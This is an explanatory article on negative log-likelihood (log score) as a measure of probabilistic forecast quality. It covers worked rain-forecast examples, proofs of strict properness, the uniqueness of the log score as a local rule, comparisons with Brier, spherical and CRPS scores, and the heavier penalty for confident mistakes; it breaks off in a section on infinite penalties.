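# Negative log-likelihood as a measure of predictive uncertainty

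## What does negative log-likelihood measure, and how is it computed?

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how well probability forecasts matched what then happened. Statisticians, meteorologists and machine-learning researchers use it to grade any model that outputs probabilities, such as a medical classifier that puts the chance of disease at 12% or a weather model that puts the chance of rain at 70%. For each case, one takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred and reverses the sign. The NLL is the average of these numbers over all cases, and lower values are better.

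Negative log-likelihood should be computed on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training and used only for evaluation. A model can memorise its training examples and give their outcomes probabilities close to 1, so its score on them is a poor guide to how well it will predict new ones.

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), a study of neural networks for genetic sequences, describes NLL as a widely used metric for predictive uncertainty, or how uncertain a model is about its own predictions. NLL takes into account the confidence of each prediction, whereas accuracy treats a correct prediction made at 51% confidence the same as one made at 99%. The difference in NLL between a hesitant prediction and a confident one is much larger when both are wrong than when both are right.

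### Five forecasts, scored by hand

Suppose first that there are only two possible outcomes. Let p be the forecast probability of the event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score of that one forecast is

−[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

One of the two terms is always zero, so the formula reduces to −ln p when the event happens and to −ln(1 − p) when it does not. Both *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) and the documentation for *log_loss*, a function in the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, give the formula in this form.

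The table applies the formula to five invented forecasts of rain.

| Day | Forecast chance of rain | What happened | Probability given to what happened | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | rain | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.80 | rain | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.30 | dry | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| 4 | 0.60 | rain | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| 5 | 0.98 | dry | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The scores add up to 5.108, and dividing by five gives an NLL of 1.022. Day 5, a confident mistake in which the forecast gave very low probability to what happened, accounts for 77% of the total. Over the first four days alone, the NLL is 0.299.

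The same recipe works for any number of classes. If there are N cases, and p(yₙ | xₙ) is the probability that the model gave to the true class yₙ after seeing the input xₙ, then

NLL = −(1/N) Σ ln p(yₙ | xₙ)

where the sum runs over all N cases. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adapt models working with both text and images, uses exactly this definition. The probabilities of the wrong classes do not appear in it. If a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.2 and the picture shows a dog, the score is −ln 0.2 = 1.609, whether the other 0.8 went entirely to "cat" or was spread over fifty animals. The meteorologist Mark Roulston, in *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"*, calls a score with this property local.

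Many systems combine several forecasts for the same input, and the score then depends on whether they average the probabilities before taking the logarithm or average the separate scores afterward. The genomics study runs each network 100 times and averages the 100 probabilities before taking the logarithm. If two runs give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5 and the score is 0.693. Averaging the two runs' separate scores would give 1.204. For tasks in which several labels can be true of one sequence, the study adds up a two-outcome score for every label, so the total tends to grow with the number of labels.

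### Why the logarithm, and in what units

The likelihood is the probability the model gave to the whole set of outcomes. If the cases are independent, this is the product of the individual probabilities. For the five days it is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.02, or about 0.006. With many cases, the product can become too small for a computer to store in ordinary double-precision arithmetic. For example, a model that gave every true outcome a probability of 0.9 would have a likelihood of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ over 10,000 cases.

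The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so taking logs replaces the tiny product with a sum of moderate numbers, one per case. Taking logs also preserves order, so when two models are tested on the same outcomes, the one with the higher likelihood always has the lower NLL. The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero, and the minus sign turns it into a penalty of zero or more. Dividing by N stops the total from growing just because the test set is larger.

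Raising e to the power of the negated NLL turns it back into a probability. Here, e^−1.022 is 0.36, the geometric mean of the five probabilities in the table. A forecaster who had given every day's outcome a probability of 0.36 would have had the same NLL.

The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the five-day score of 1.022 nats is 1.47 bits. Changing the base multiplies every score by the same factor, so it does not affect rankings, but comparing published scores requires knowing which base each one uses.

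*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (Roulston and Smith, 2002) explains the score in bits as the length of a message. Two people have the same forecast, and one of them learns the outcome and sends it to the other. They have agreed in advance on the most efficient code for that forecast, which gives likely outcomes short messages and unlikely outcomes long ones. An outcome with forecast probability f then takes −log₂ f bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. The score is the information the recipient still lacked after reading the forecast. In the rain example, using the forecast made the messages longer, at an average of 1.47 bits a day instead of the one bit needed for a plain yes or no.

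### Names and origin

Roulston and Smith call their score ignorance, and meteorologists still use the term "ignorance score". The more common names in machine-learning software are log loss, logistic loss and cross-entropy loss, which scikit-learn lists as names for one function. Cross-entropy, a term from information theory, compares a forecast distribution p with a second distribution by averaging −ln p under the second. When the second distribution is the observed label, with probability 1 on the true class and 0 elsewhere, the cross-entropy equals −ln p of the true class. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) gives both expressions for NLL and sets them equal.

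Perplexity is e raised to the power of the NLL in nats. A uniform guess among k outcomes has a perplexity of k, so the five forecasts' perplexity of 2.78 falls between that of a uniform guess among two outcomes and that of one among three. Researchers use perplexity mostly for language models, which assign probabilities to tokens, the pieces of text they predict one at a time.

Conventions of sign and scale also vary. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the log score without a minus sign, so higher is better and the forecast for day 1 would score −0.105. Most of the newer literature treats lower as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Some authors report the sum over all cases instead of the mean, which would turn 1.022 into 5.108 here.

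The statistician I. J. Good proposed the score in his 1952 paper *Rational Decisions*, and he already had weather forecasters in mind. According to Bröcker and Smith (2006) in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, he also proposed tying the UK Met Office's money to how well its forecasts scored. The score was attractive for this purpose because it is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Meteorologists developed much of the later practice of forecast evaluation. In machine learning, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) described NLL in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* as a standard measure of a probabilistic model's quality.

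### What counts as a good score

An NLL of 1.022 is hard to interpret without a reference value. The lowest possible NLL for discrete outcomes is 0, which a model reaches only by giving probability 1 to every outcome that occurs, and there is no upper limit. If the inputs do not fully determine the outcome, as with tomorrow's weather, even a forecaster that gives the true probabilities will average more than 0, and nobody can calculate that average exactly without knowing those probabilities.

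A more useful comparison is with a forecaster who knows nothing and spreads probability evenly over K classes. The true class always gets probability 1/K, so the NLL is always ln K, which is 0.693 for two classes, 2.303 for ten and 6.908 for a thousand. The rain forecasts gave the actual outcome the higher probability on four days out of five, yet their NLL of 1.022 is worse than the 0.693 from forecasting 50% every day.

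The fairer baseline is usually a forecaster who knows only how common each class is. If class k makes up a fraction qₖ of the cases and the forecaster always reports those fractions, the NLL is −Σ qₖ ln qₖ, which is the entropy of the class frequencies. It rained on three of the five days, so this baseline is 0.673. In practice the frequencies must come from earlier data, and if they have shifted since, the baseline forecaster's NLL is slightly higher than the formula gives.

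Roulston and Smith used a baseline of this kind to judge real forecasts of whether each day at London's Heathrow airport would be warmer or colder than average for the season, over almost two years. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran 51 simulations a day, differing mainly in their starting conditions, and the forecast probability of a warm day was roughly the share of simulations that came out warmer than average. Without a forecast, the score is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. Forecasts up to three days ahead averaged about 0.63 bits, or 0.44 nats. The score worsened at longer ranges and reached 1 bit at nine days, when the simulations contained no detectable information beyond the seasonal average.

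NLL figures cannot be compared across datasets, because their baselines differ. For example, if a disease affects 1% of patients, a model that gives everyone a 1% risk has an NLL of 0.056, so a classifier that scores 0.06 does worse than this baseline. On a dataset where half the patients are ill, the baseline is 0.693, and a classifier that scores 0.40 would show real skill despite its higher NLL. Gneiting and Raftery accept direct comparison only where the forecasts cover exactly the same set of situations, because some seasons and places are easier to predict than others.

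Dividing a score by its baseline makes scores more comparable across datasets. Roulston and Smith suggest dividing by the logarithm of the number of categories, with categories chosen to be equally common, so that a result below 1 means the forecast predicted better than the historical frequencies. This corrects for how common the classes are, but not for inputs that are more informative in one dataset than in another.

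### Training loss and evaluation metric

Many classifiers are also trained by minimising NLL. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average NLL on the training examples. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this is the classical method of maximum likelihood, since the parameters that minimise NLL are those that make the observed data most probable. In evaluation, the parameters stay fixed, and the average NLL over held-out data measures how well the model predicts.

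NLL and error rate can move in opposite directions. A neural network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training NLL by becoming more confident about them. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer network during training on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of images in 100 classes. Late in training, its NLL on test images got worse while its error rate on those images fell from 29% to 27%. The probabilities it assigned had become worse even as its classifications improved, which neither the training loss nor the error rate would have revealed.

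A third common use of NLL is deciding when to stop training. Developers track it on a separate validation set and keep the version of the model with the lowest value. Selecting the model this way biases that value, so the final evaluation needs data that played no part in the choice. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) also reports that, across a variety of models, stopping at the lowest validation loss minimised neither calibration error (the mismatch between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) nor refinement error (the failure to separate cases that turn out differently).

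### The metrics reported beside it

Papers that report NLL usually report other metrics as well. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of cases in which the class with the highest predicted probability was the true one. The rain forecasts have an accuracy of 80%.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared distance between forecast and outcome. For a yes-or-no event, it is the average of (1 − p)² over all cases, where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. Over the five days, the score is 0.252, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. With more than two classes, the usual definition sums the squared differences over all classes, and applying that definition to two outcomes doubles the score.

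Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, illustrates calibration with snow that falls on 90% of the days for which the forecast chance was 90%. To estimate a classifier's ECE, one groups predictions into bins by confidence (the probability of the predicted class), finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases per bin. The result depends on the choice of bins. The rain forecasts have an ECE of 0.356 with five equal bins between 0 and 1, and 0.396 with ten. For this reason, *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) advises reading ECE together with NLL and the Brier score. A useless forecast can also have a low ECE. Forecasting a 60% chance of rain on each of the five days would give an ECE of zero, since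 it rained on 60% of them, but would not distinguish the wet days from the dry ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only that ability to tell cases apart. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. The table has six pairs of a wet day and a dry day, and the forecasts rank three of them correctly, so the AUROC is 0.5. Halving every forecast would keep the days in the same order, so the AUROC would not change, but the NLL would fall from 1.022 to 0.751, mostly because the forecast for day 5 would drop from 98% to 49%.

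## Why does honest reporting give the best expected score?

Suppose a forecaster believes that outcome k has probability pₖ but reports qₖ. The expected score of the report is the average of the scores it would get under each outcome, weighted by the forecaster's probabilities pₖ. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

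Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the condition, in 1956.

### The proof for two outcomes

Let p be the probability that the forecaster believes an event has, and let q be the probability reported. The expected log score is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

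Differentiating with respect to q gives

L′(q) = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / [q(1 − q)]

The denominator is positive when q is between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as q − p. The expected score therefore falls until q reaches p and rises after that, so its only minimum is at q = p. A forecaster who thinks both outcomes are possible would expect an infinite penalty for reporting exactly 0 or 1. For a forecaster who is certain of the event, L(q) = −ln q, which is lowest at the honest report, q = 1.

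For example, someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a score of 0.611 from reporting 70%. Reporting 90% raises the expected score to 0.765, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.693.

### Any number of outcomes

With more than two outcomes, it is easier to split the expected score into two parts:

−Σ pₖ ln qₖ = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ + Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

Expected NLL is the entropy of p (the first sum on the right) plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p (the second sum). The entropy does not depend on q, so the choice of report affects only the KL divergence. We still need to show that this divergence is zero for an honest report and positive for any other, which is Gibbs' inequality.

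The proof needs one fact about logarithms: ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Put x = qₖ/pₖ, multiply by pₖ, and add up over all the outcomes that the forecaster thinks possible:

Σ pₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ) ≤ Σ pₖ(qₖ/pₖ − 1) = Σ qₖ − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because the reported probabilities add up to no more than 1. The left-hand side is the negative of the KL divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only if qₖ = pₖ for every outcome, so NLL is strictly proper.

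The table works through an invented case in which a forecaster exaggerates the chance of the likeliest weather.

| Outcome | Belief | Exaggerated report | Log score of the belief | Log score of the exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.357 |
| Cloud | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.204 | 1.609 |
| Rain | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.609 | 2.303 |
| Expected score | | | 1.030 | 1.122 |

The exaggerated report scores better on sunny days, which the forecaster expects half the time. Its expected score is still worse, because it loses more on cloudy or wet days than it gains on sunny ones. The honest report's expected score of 1.030 is the entropy of the forecaster's beliefs, and the 0.092 that exaggeration adds is the KL divergence between the two reports. The divergence is not symmetric, so a forecaster who believed the exaggerated numbers and reported the milder ones would expect to do 0.085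 worse than by reporting honestly.

The identity also explains why the difference between two models' scores is easier to interpret than either score alone. On the same cases, the entropy term is the same for both models, so subtracting one NLL from the other cancels it. The difference estimates how much closer one model is to the true probabilities in KL divergence, even though those probabilities are unknown. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives a more direct interpretation that doesn't involve the true probabilities. An advantage of one bit means that the better model gave the actual outcomes twice as much probability on average, using the geometric mean.

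### From honest forecasters to accurate models

The same proof applies to a neural network, which has no beliefs to misreport, if p stands for the true probabilities instead of a forecaster's beliefs. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* describe two people, Alice and Babur, who predict a long series of independent yes-or-no events. Both report what they believe, but only Alice has the right probability. Under a strictly proper rule, she ends up with the better average score.

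Waghmare and Ziegel state a corresponding theorem for models that receive an input before each prediction: under a strictly proper rule, a model reaches its lowest expected score only when it gives the true conditional probabilities for essentially every input. A medical classifier therefore cannot offset overconfidence about some patients with underconfidence about others, because both errors add to its KL divergence.

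Bröcker and Smith argue that properness matters even if one doubts that true probabilities exist. Any forecast can be used to calculate expected scores for both itself and a second forecast. Under an improper rule, the second forecast can have the better expected score, so the rule would favour it even if the outcomes did follow the first. They regard such a rule as internally inconsistent, regardless of whether anyone is trying to influence a forecaster's behaviour.

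### Scores that fail to reward honesty

One intuitive score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide for a forecasting website, uses a fair die to show what is wrong with this "naive" score. The chance of rolling a six is 1/6, or about 17%, and the guide compares a report of 17% with reports of 5% and 30%. The table gives the expected result of each report under five measures. Higher is better for accuracy and the naive score, and lower is better for the other three.

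| Reported chance of a six | Accuracy | Naive score | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.153 | 0.542 |
| 17% | 0.833 | 0.720 | 0.280 | 0.139 | 0.451 |
| 30% | 0.833 | 0.633 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.498 |

The naive score is best for the report of 5%, and a report of 0% would do better still, at 0.833. Absolute error, the distance between the reported probability and an outcome coded as 0 or 1, has the same fault because for a yes-or-no event it is one minus the naive score. Its expected value is

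p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

The expected error is a straight line in q, so it is lowest at an endpoint: q = 1 if p is above one half and q = 0 if p is below it. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain would expect an error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1.

Accuracy has a milder defect. It is the same for all three reports because each makes "no six" the more likely outcome. Gneiting and Raftery classify accuracy as proper but not strictly proper, which means that an honest report gets the best expected score, but so does any other report with the same most likely class. A developer who selects models by accuracy alone may therefore choose one whose probabilities are far too extreme.

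The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, so both give the report of 17% the best expected score. The Brier score ranks 5% above 30%, while the log score reverses that order. Strict properness determines which report is best, but not how to rank the imperfect ones. Since real models are always imperfect, the choice between strictly proper rules can change which model ranks first.

A useless forecast can have an ECE of zero, as the constant 60% forecast of rain showed, but NLL can distinguish it from an informative one. Suppose that a fifth of a clinic's patients have an 80% risk of a disease and the rest have a 5% risk, so that 20% of all patients fall ill. A model that reports each patient's true risk has an ECE of zero, apart from chance variation in the sample. So does a model that ignores the patients' records and gives everyone a 20% risk. Gneiting and Raftery note that forecasts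 of the historical average are calibrated by construction. The expected NLL is 0.259 for the informative model and 0.500 for the model that gives everyone the same risk.

### The only local rule

The log score and the naive score both depend only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, which makes them local, but the naive score is improper. With three or more possible outcomes, the log score is the only smooth local rule that is strictly proper, apart from rescaling it (for example, to bits) or adding a constant.

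Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966, and McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a short version of the argument. Let f(x) be the penalty when the actual outcome had a reported probability of x. With three outcomes, the expected penalty is

p₁ f(q₁) + p₂ f(q₂) + p₃ f(q₃), where q₃ = 1 − q₁ − q₂

If the rule is proper, this must be lowest at the honest report. Setting the derivatives with respect to q₁ and q₂ to zero there gives

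p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂) = p₃ f′(p₃)

This must hold for every possible belief. Since p₁ and p₂ can take any values that leave some probability for the third outcome, x f′(x) must have the same value at every x between 0 and 1. If that value is −c, then f′(x) = −c/x, and the only functions with this slope are −c ln x plus a constant. McCutcheon also proves that any strictly decreasing, strictly proper penalty of this kind is smooth, so one need not assume smoothness.

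The argument fails for two outcomes because the probability of one determines the probability of the other. Every scoring rule is then local, so requiring locality excludes none of them. Setting the derivative to zero gives only p f′(p) = (1 − p) f′(1 − p), which relates the slope at p to the slope at 1 − p but does not otherwise constrain it. The Brier penalty (1 − x)² satisfies this equation, since both sides equal −2p(1 − p).

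*Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) establishes the corresponding result for continuous quantities such as temperature, with the height of the forecast's density curve at the outcome in place of the probability. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) describes a wider family of proper rules that also use derivatives of the curve at that point.

### Is locality a virtue?

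If locality is essential, the theorem leaves no alternative to the log score for three or more outcomes. Forecasters disagree about whether it is.

McCutcheon defends the log score with an experiment in which someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and rolls a die of unknown bias only if the coin lands tails. The three outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, while Beatrice gives them 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. Under the Brier score summed over all three outcomes, Amy gets 0.140 and Beatrice gets 0.135, so Amy does worse only because of how she divided the remaining 0.3 between the two tails outcomes. Their log scores are equal, at 0.357, because the log score depends only on the probability each gave to heads.

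A nonlocal rule can favour the forecast that gave the actual outcome less probability. If the first of three classes is the true one, a forecast of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a summed Brier score of 0.500, while a forecast of 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275 has a better (lower) score of 0.454. Du shows that several widely used families of nonlocal proper rules can do this however large the ratio between the two probabilities, and considers it a reason to include the log score in every evaluation. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, says that students scored this way would probably think it unfair. He also points out that only the log score agrees with Bayesian updating, which multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened.

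Log scores also add up consistently. McCutcheon considers two forecasters who treat rain in New York and rain in Tokyo as independent. The first gives each city a 1/2 chance of rain, and the second gives New York 1/3 and Tokyo 4/5. It rains in both. Lower scores are better, so adding the Brier scores for the two cities favors the second forecaster, 0.484 to 0.500. Scoring the four possible combinations of weather as a single forecast favors the first, 0.750 to 0.844. The log score gives the first forecaster 1.386 and the second 1.322 by either method, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

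The main objection to a local rule is that it gives no credit for a near miss. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20°C, and two forecasts each gave 20°C a probability of 0.3. One put the rest of its probability on 19°C and 21°C, and the other put it on temperatures below freezing. Their log scores are identical, though the first forecast would have been far more useful to someone deciding what to wear. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have proposed distance-sensitive scores for this reason. The most popular is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It takes the Brier score for the event that the quantity falls at or below a threshold, and adds up these scores over all thresholds.

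Du disputes that the CRPS reliably rewards probability near the outcome. A given forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome lands at the forecast's median, even if the forecast gave that value no probability. In his example, two forecasts each have a density curve with two humps and a gap between them. The outcome falls in the middle of the first forecast's gap, where the second forecast put much more probability, yet the CRPS gives the first forecast the better score. This weakness of the CRPS does not answer the complaint about the log score, which still treats the two temperature forecasts as equally good.

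Others object to the asymmetry of the KL divergence. According to McCutcheon, the economist Reinhard Selten argued that if one of two theories is right, the expected loss from reporting the other should be the same whichever is right. The Brier score and the CRPS have this property, but the log score does not. Its two losses in the weather table were 0.092 and 0.085.

Bröcker and Smith find locality desirable but consider the case for it less compelling than the case for properness. They think nonlocal scores could be appropriate when one knows in advance that a good forecast should be smooth, when forecasts give zero probability to events that happen, or when the measurement of the outcome is uncertain.

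The choice between log and quadratic scores often changes rankings very little. Bickel compared the scores of 1,030 Stanford students who had assigned probabilities to the four possible answers to each question on a 15-question exam. The rank correlation between total log scores and total quadratic scores, which rank students the same way as the Brier score, was 0.991, though it fell as low as 0.906 on individual questions. In an earlier study of stock-price forecasts by 72 people, the correlation was 0.864 even after averaging over ten sessions. Locality seems easiest to defend when the classes have no natural order, as with animal species, and hardest when being nearly right has practical value.

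### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the forecaster wants the lowest expected score. Someone who dislikes risk may care more about avoiding a terrible score than improving the average, and will then move their report toward equal probabilities. Someone who enjoys risk will make their report more extreme. Bickel cites a calculation for the quadratic score in which a risk-averse forecaster who believes an event has a 90% chance would do best to report about 64%. In his own analysis, the distortions were much smaller in many situations, and the log score was usually the least affected. The assumption also fails for contestants who care only about finishing first.

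The proof also assumes that the forecast does not change the outcome's probability, since the derivative above treats p as fixed while q varies. But a published prediction that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money, which makes failure more likely. The forecaster could then lower the expected score by making the outcome more predictable, which reduces the entropy term.

Finally, the evaluator must apply the rule unchanged and check that the reported probabilities add up to no more than 1. The log score uses only the probability given to the class that occurred, so without this check a model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving every class a probability of 1. Multiplying all scores by the same positive number or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome keeps the rule proper. Other changes, such as clipping the probabilities, can make it improper. Gneiting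 and Raftery warn that even skill scores are generally improper. These rescale a forecaster's average score so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. For the skill score based on the Brier score, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

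## How large is the penalty for a confident mistake?

All strictly proper scoring rules give the honest report the best expected score, but they differ greatly in how heavily they penalize a bad report. The table compares the log score and the Brier score for a yes-or-no event.

| Probability given to what happened | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
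| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.810 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.980 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.998 |
| 0.000001 | 13.816 | 0.999998 |

Each tenfold cut in the probability assigned to the actual outcome adds ln 10, or 2.303, to the log score, which has no upper limit. The Brier score cannot exceed 1 and is already about 0.98 when that probability is 0.01, so cutting the probability further to one in a million adds only 0.02.

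Extra confidence improves the score only slightly when the forecast is right. Raising a forecast from 0.9 to 0.999 lowers the negative log-likelihood by 0.104 if the event happens and raises it by 4.605 if it does not, so it takes about 44 successes to offset one failure. The change improves the average score only if the forecaster is right more than 97.8% of the time. Under the Brier score, it takes about 19 successes to offset one failure, and the forecaster must be right more than 94.9% of the time.

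Machine-learning researchers often cite this penalty when they choose NLL. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) tunes the confidence of ensembles (groups of models that pool their predictions) by minimising NLL. The paper describes NLL as strongly penalising low uncertainty when a prediction is wrong.

### Overconfidence against underconfidence

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9. One forecaster reports 0.99 and another reports 0.81, so both are off by 0.09. Compared with reporting 0.9, reporting 0.99 raises the expected negative log-likelihood by 0.144 nats, and reporting 0.81 raises it by 0.031. The expected Brier score rises by the squared error, which is 0.0081 for both.

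The difference comes from the slope of the expected score. At a report q, the slope is (q − p)/[q(1 − q)] for the log score, as derived earlier, and 2(q − p) for the Brier score. Both get steeper as q moves away from the true probability p, but the log score's slope is also divided by q(1 − q), which shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. When p = 0.9, the log score's slope is 9.09 at q = 0.99 and −0.58 at q = 0.81, while the Brier score's slope is 0.18 and −0.18 at the same points.

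Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, describe proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events by the weight they place on each probability t between 0 and 1. The Brier score weights all probabilities equally, while the log score gives t a weight of 1/[t(1 − t)]. That weight is 4 at a probability of 0.5, about 101 at 0.01 and about 1,001 at 0.001.

Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that the asymmetry is general. Let p be greater than one half, and let d be the size of the error. The expected log score of reporting p + d, minus that of reporting p − d, is

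D(d) = p ln[(p − d)/(p + d)] + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p + d)/(1 − p − d)]

This is zero when d is zero, and its derivative is

D′(d) = 2d²(2p − 1) / {[p² − d²][(1 − p)² − d²]}

The derivative is positive for any d between 0 and 1 − p, so the overconfident report has the worse expected score. At p = 0.5 the difference disappears.

The more cautious of two forecasts does not always have the better expected log score. If both are overconfident or both are underconfident, the one closer to the true probability scores better. If one is overconfident and the other underconfident, the overconfident one can still score better if it is sufficiently closer. For example, when the true probability is 0.9, forecasts of 0.81 and about 0.958 have the same expected log score. A forecast between 0.958 and 0.99 has a worse expected log score than 0.81 but a better expected Brier score.

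The asymmetry also depends on measuring errors as differences in probability. Suppose the true probability is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Reporting 0.99 multiplies those odds by 11, while reporting 0.45 divides them by 11. Reporting 0.45 adds 0.453 nats to the expected loss, about three times as much as reporting 0.99. Overconfidence therefore adds more loss than underconfidence when both reports miss the truth by the same amount in probability, but it can add less when they miss by the same factor in odds.

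Machete thinks the choice of scoring rule should depend on which error would do more harm. He recommends the log score for forecasts of drought in the UK, because water companies that underestimate the risk may not restrict water use in time. For forecasts of extreme inflation, he prefers the spherical rule, described below, because an exaggerated forecast could set off panic buying.

### Two classifiers in opposite orders

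The same difference can change which of two models ranks first. Classifier A answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.999. Classifier B answers 90% correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.90. The table shows separately how much each classifier's correct answers and mistakes add to its average score.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
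|---|---|---|
| Log score, correct answers | 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.001 | 0.90 × 0.105 = 0.095 |
| Log score, mistakes | 0.05 × 6.908 = 0.345 | 0.10 × 2.303 = 0.230 |
| **NLL** | **0.346** | **0.325** |
| Brier score, correct answers | 0.95 × 0.000001 = 0.000 | 0.90 × 0.010 = 0.009 |
| Brier score, mistakes | 0.05 × 0.998 = 0.050 | 0.10 × 0.810 = 0.081 |
| **Average Brier score** | **0.050** | **0.090** |

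B has the better NLL, but A has the better Brier score. A makes half as many mistakes as B, but the log score penalizes each one three times as heavily, so mistakes add 0.115 more to A's NLL than to B's. A's greater confidence when it is right offsets only 0.094 of this. The Brier score penalizes each of A's mistakes only 1.23 times as heavily as one of B's, so making half as many gives A a clear advantage.

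B's lead is narrow. A would match B's NLL if its accuracy rose from 95% to 95.3%, and would beat it comfortably, with an NLL of 0.199, if it gave the same answers but reported a probability of 0.95. A is the better choice for someone who needs only the answers, but someone who will act on the stated probabilities has reason to worry about A, because it is wrong 50 times as often as those probabilities imply.

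Merkle and Steyvers found a similar reversal among human forecasters. They compared ten people who gave probabilities for the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. The rank correlation between the Brier and log scores was only 0.15. One person who tended towards extreme forecasts ranked third by Brier score and last by log score, and four others moved four places. With so few questions, a handful of answers can decide the order. Giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.001 on two questions would add 0.66 to a 21-question average log score, which is more than the gap of 0.59 between the best and worst forecasters.

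The choice of rule mattered much less in their larger comparison of 624 people with the crowd's average forecast. The average beat slightly more than 80% of the people under either rule.

### The spherical rule

The spherical rule, also strictly proper, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of all outcomes. This score lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better, so the penalty used here is 1 minus the score.

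For a yes-or-no event, the penalty is 0.890 when the outcome was assigned a probability of 0.1 and 0.990 when it was assigned 0.01. It therefore levels off much as the Brier score does. Classifier A again does better, with a penalty of 0.050 against 0.094.

The spherical rule penalizes overconfidence less than equally large underconfidence, the opposite of the log score. When the true probability is 0.9, reporting 0.99 adds 0.0046 to the expected penalty and reporting 0.81 adds 0.0065. Machete proves that the more confident of two equal and opposite errors always has the better expected spherical score.

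The economist Daniel Friedman argued that a good scoring rule should give a better expected score to the report that is closer to the truth, under some measure of distance. According to Bickel, Friedman proved that the quadratic and spherical rules have this property and conjectured that the log score lacks it under every measure of distance. Robert Nau replied in 1985 that the property adds only a consistency condition on how reports are ordered, and that this condition is hard to justify.

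On a single yes-or-no question, the log, quadratic and spherical rules rank forecasters identically, because assigning a higher probability to the actual outcome always improves the score. Their rankings can differ over several questions, as they did for the ten forecasters above, or when a question has more than two possible answers. In Bickel's exam data, total spherical scores had a rank correlation of 0.997 with quadratic scores and 0.992 with log scores.

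Individual students could still have lost out. On one question, up to 30.7% of the class would have been involved in cases where a student gave the correct answer more probability than a classmate did but did not get a better spherical score. The corresponding figure for quadratic scoring was 28.4%. Such cases cannot occur with the log score.

### What an infinite penalty means

If a forecast gives probability zero to something that happens, its log score is infinite. Merkle and Steyvers note that some researchers count this sensitivity as an advantage because it matches the interests of a Kelly bettor, a gambler who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth.

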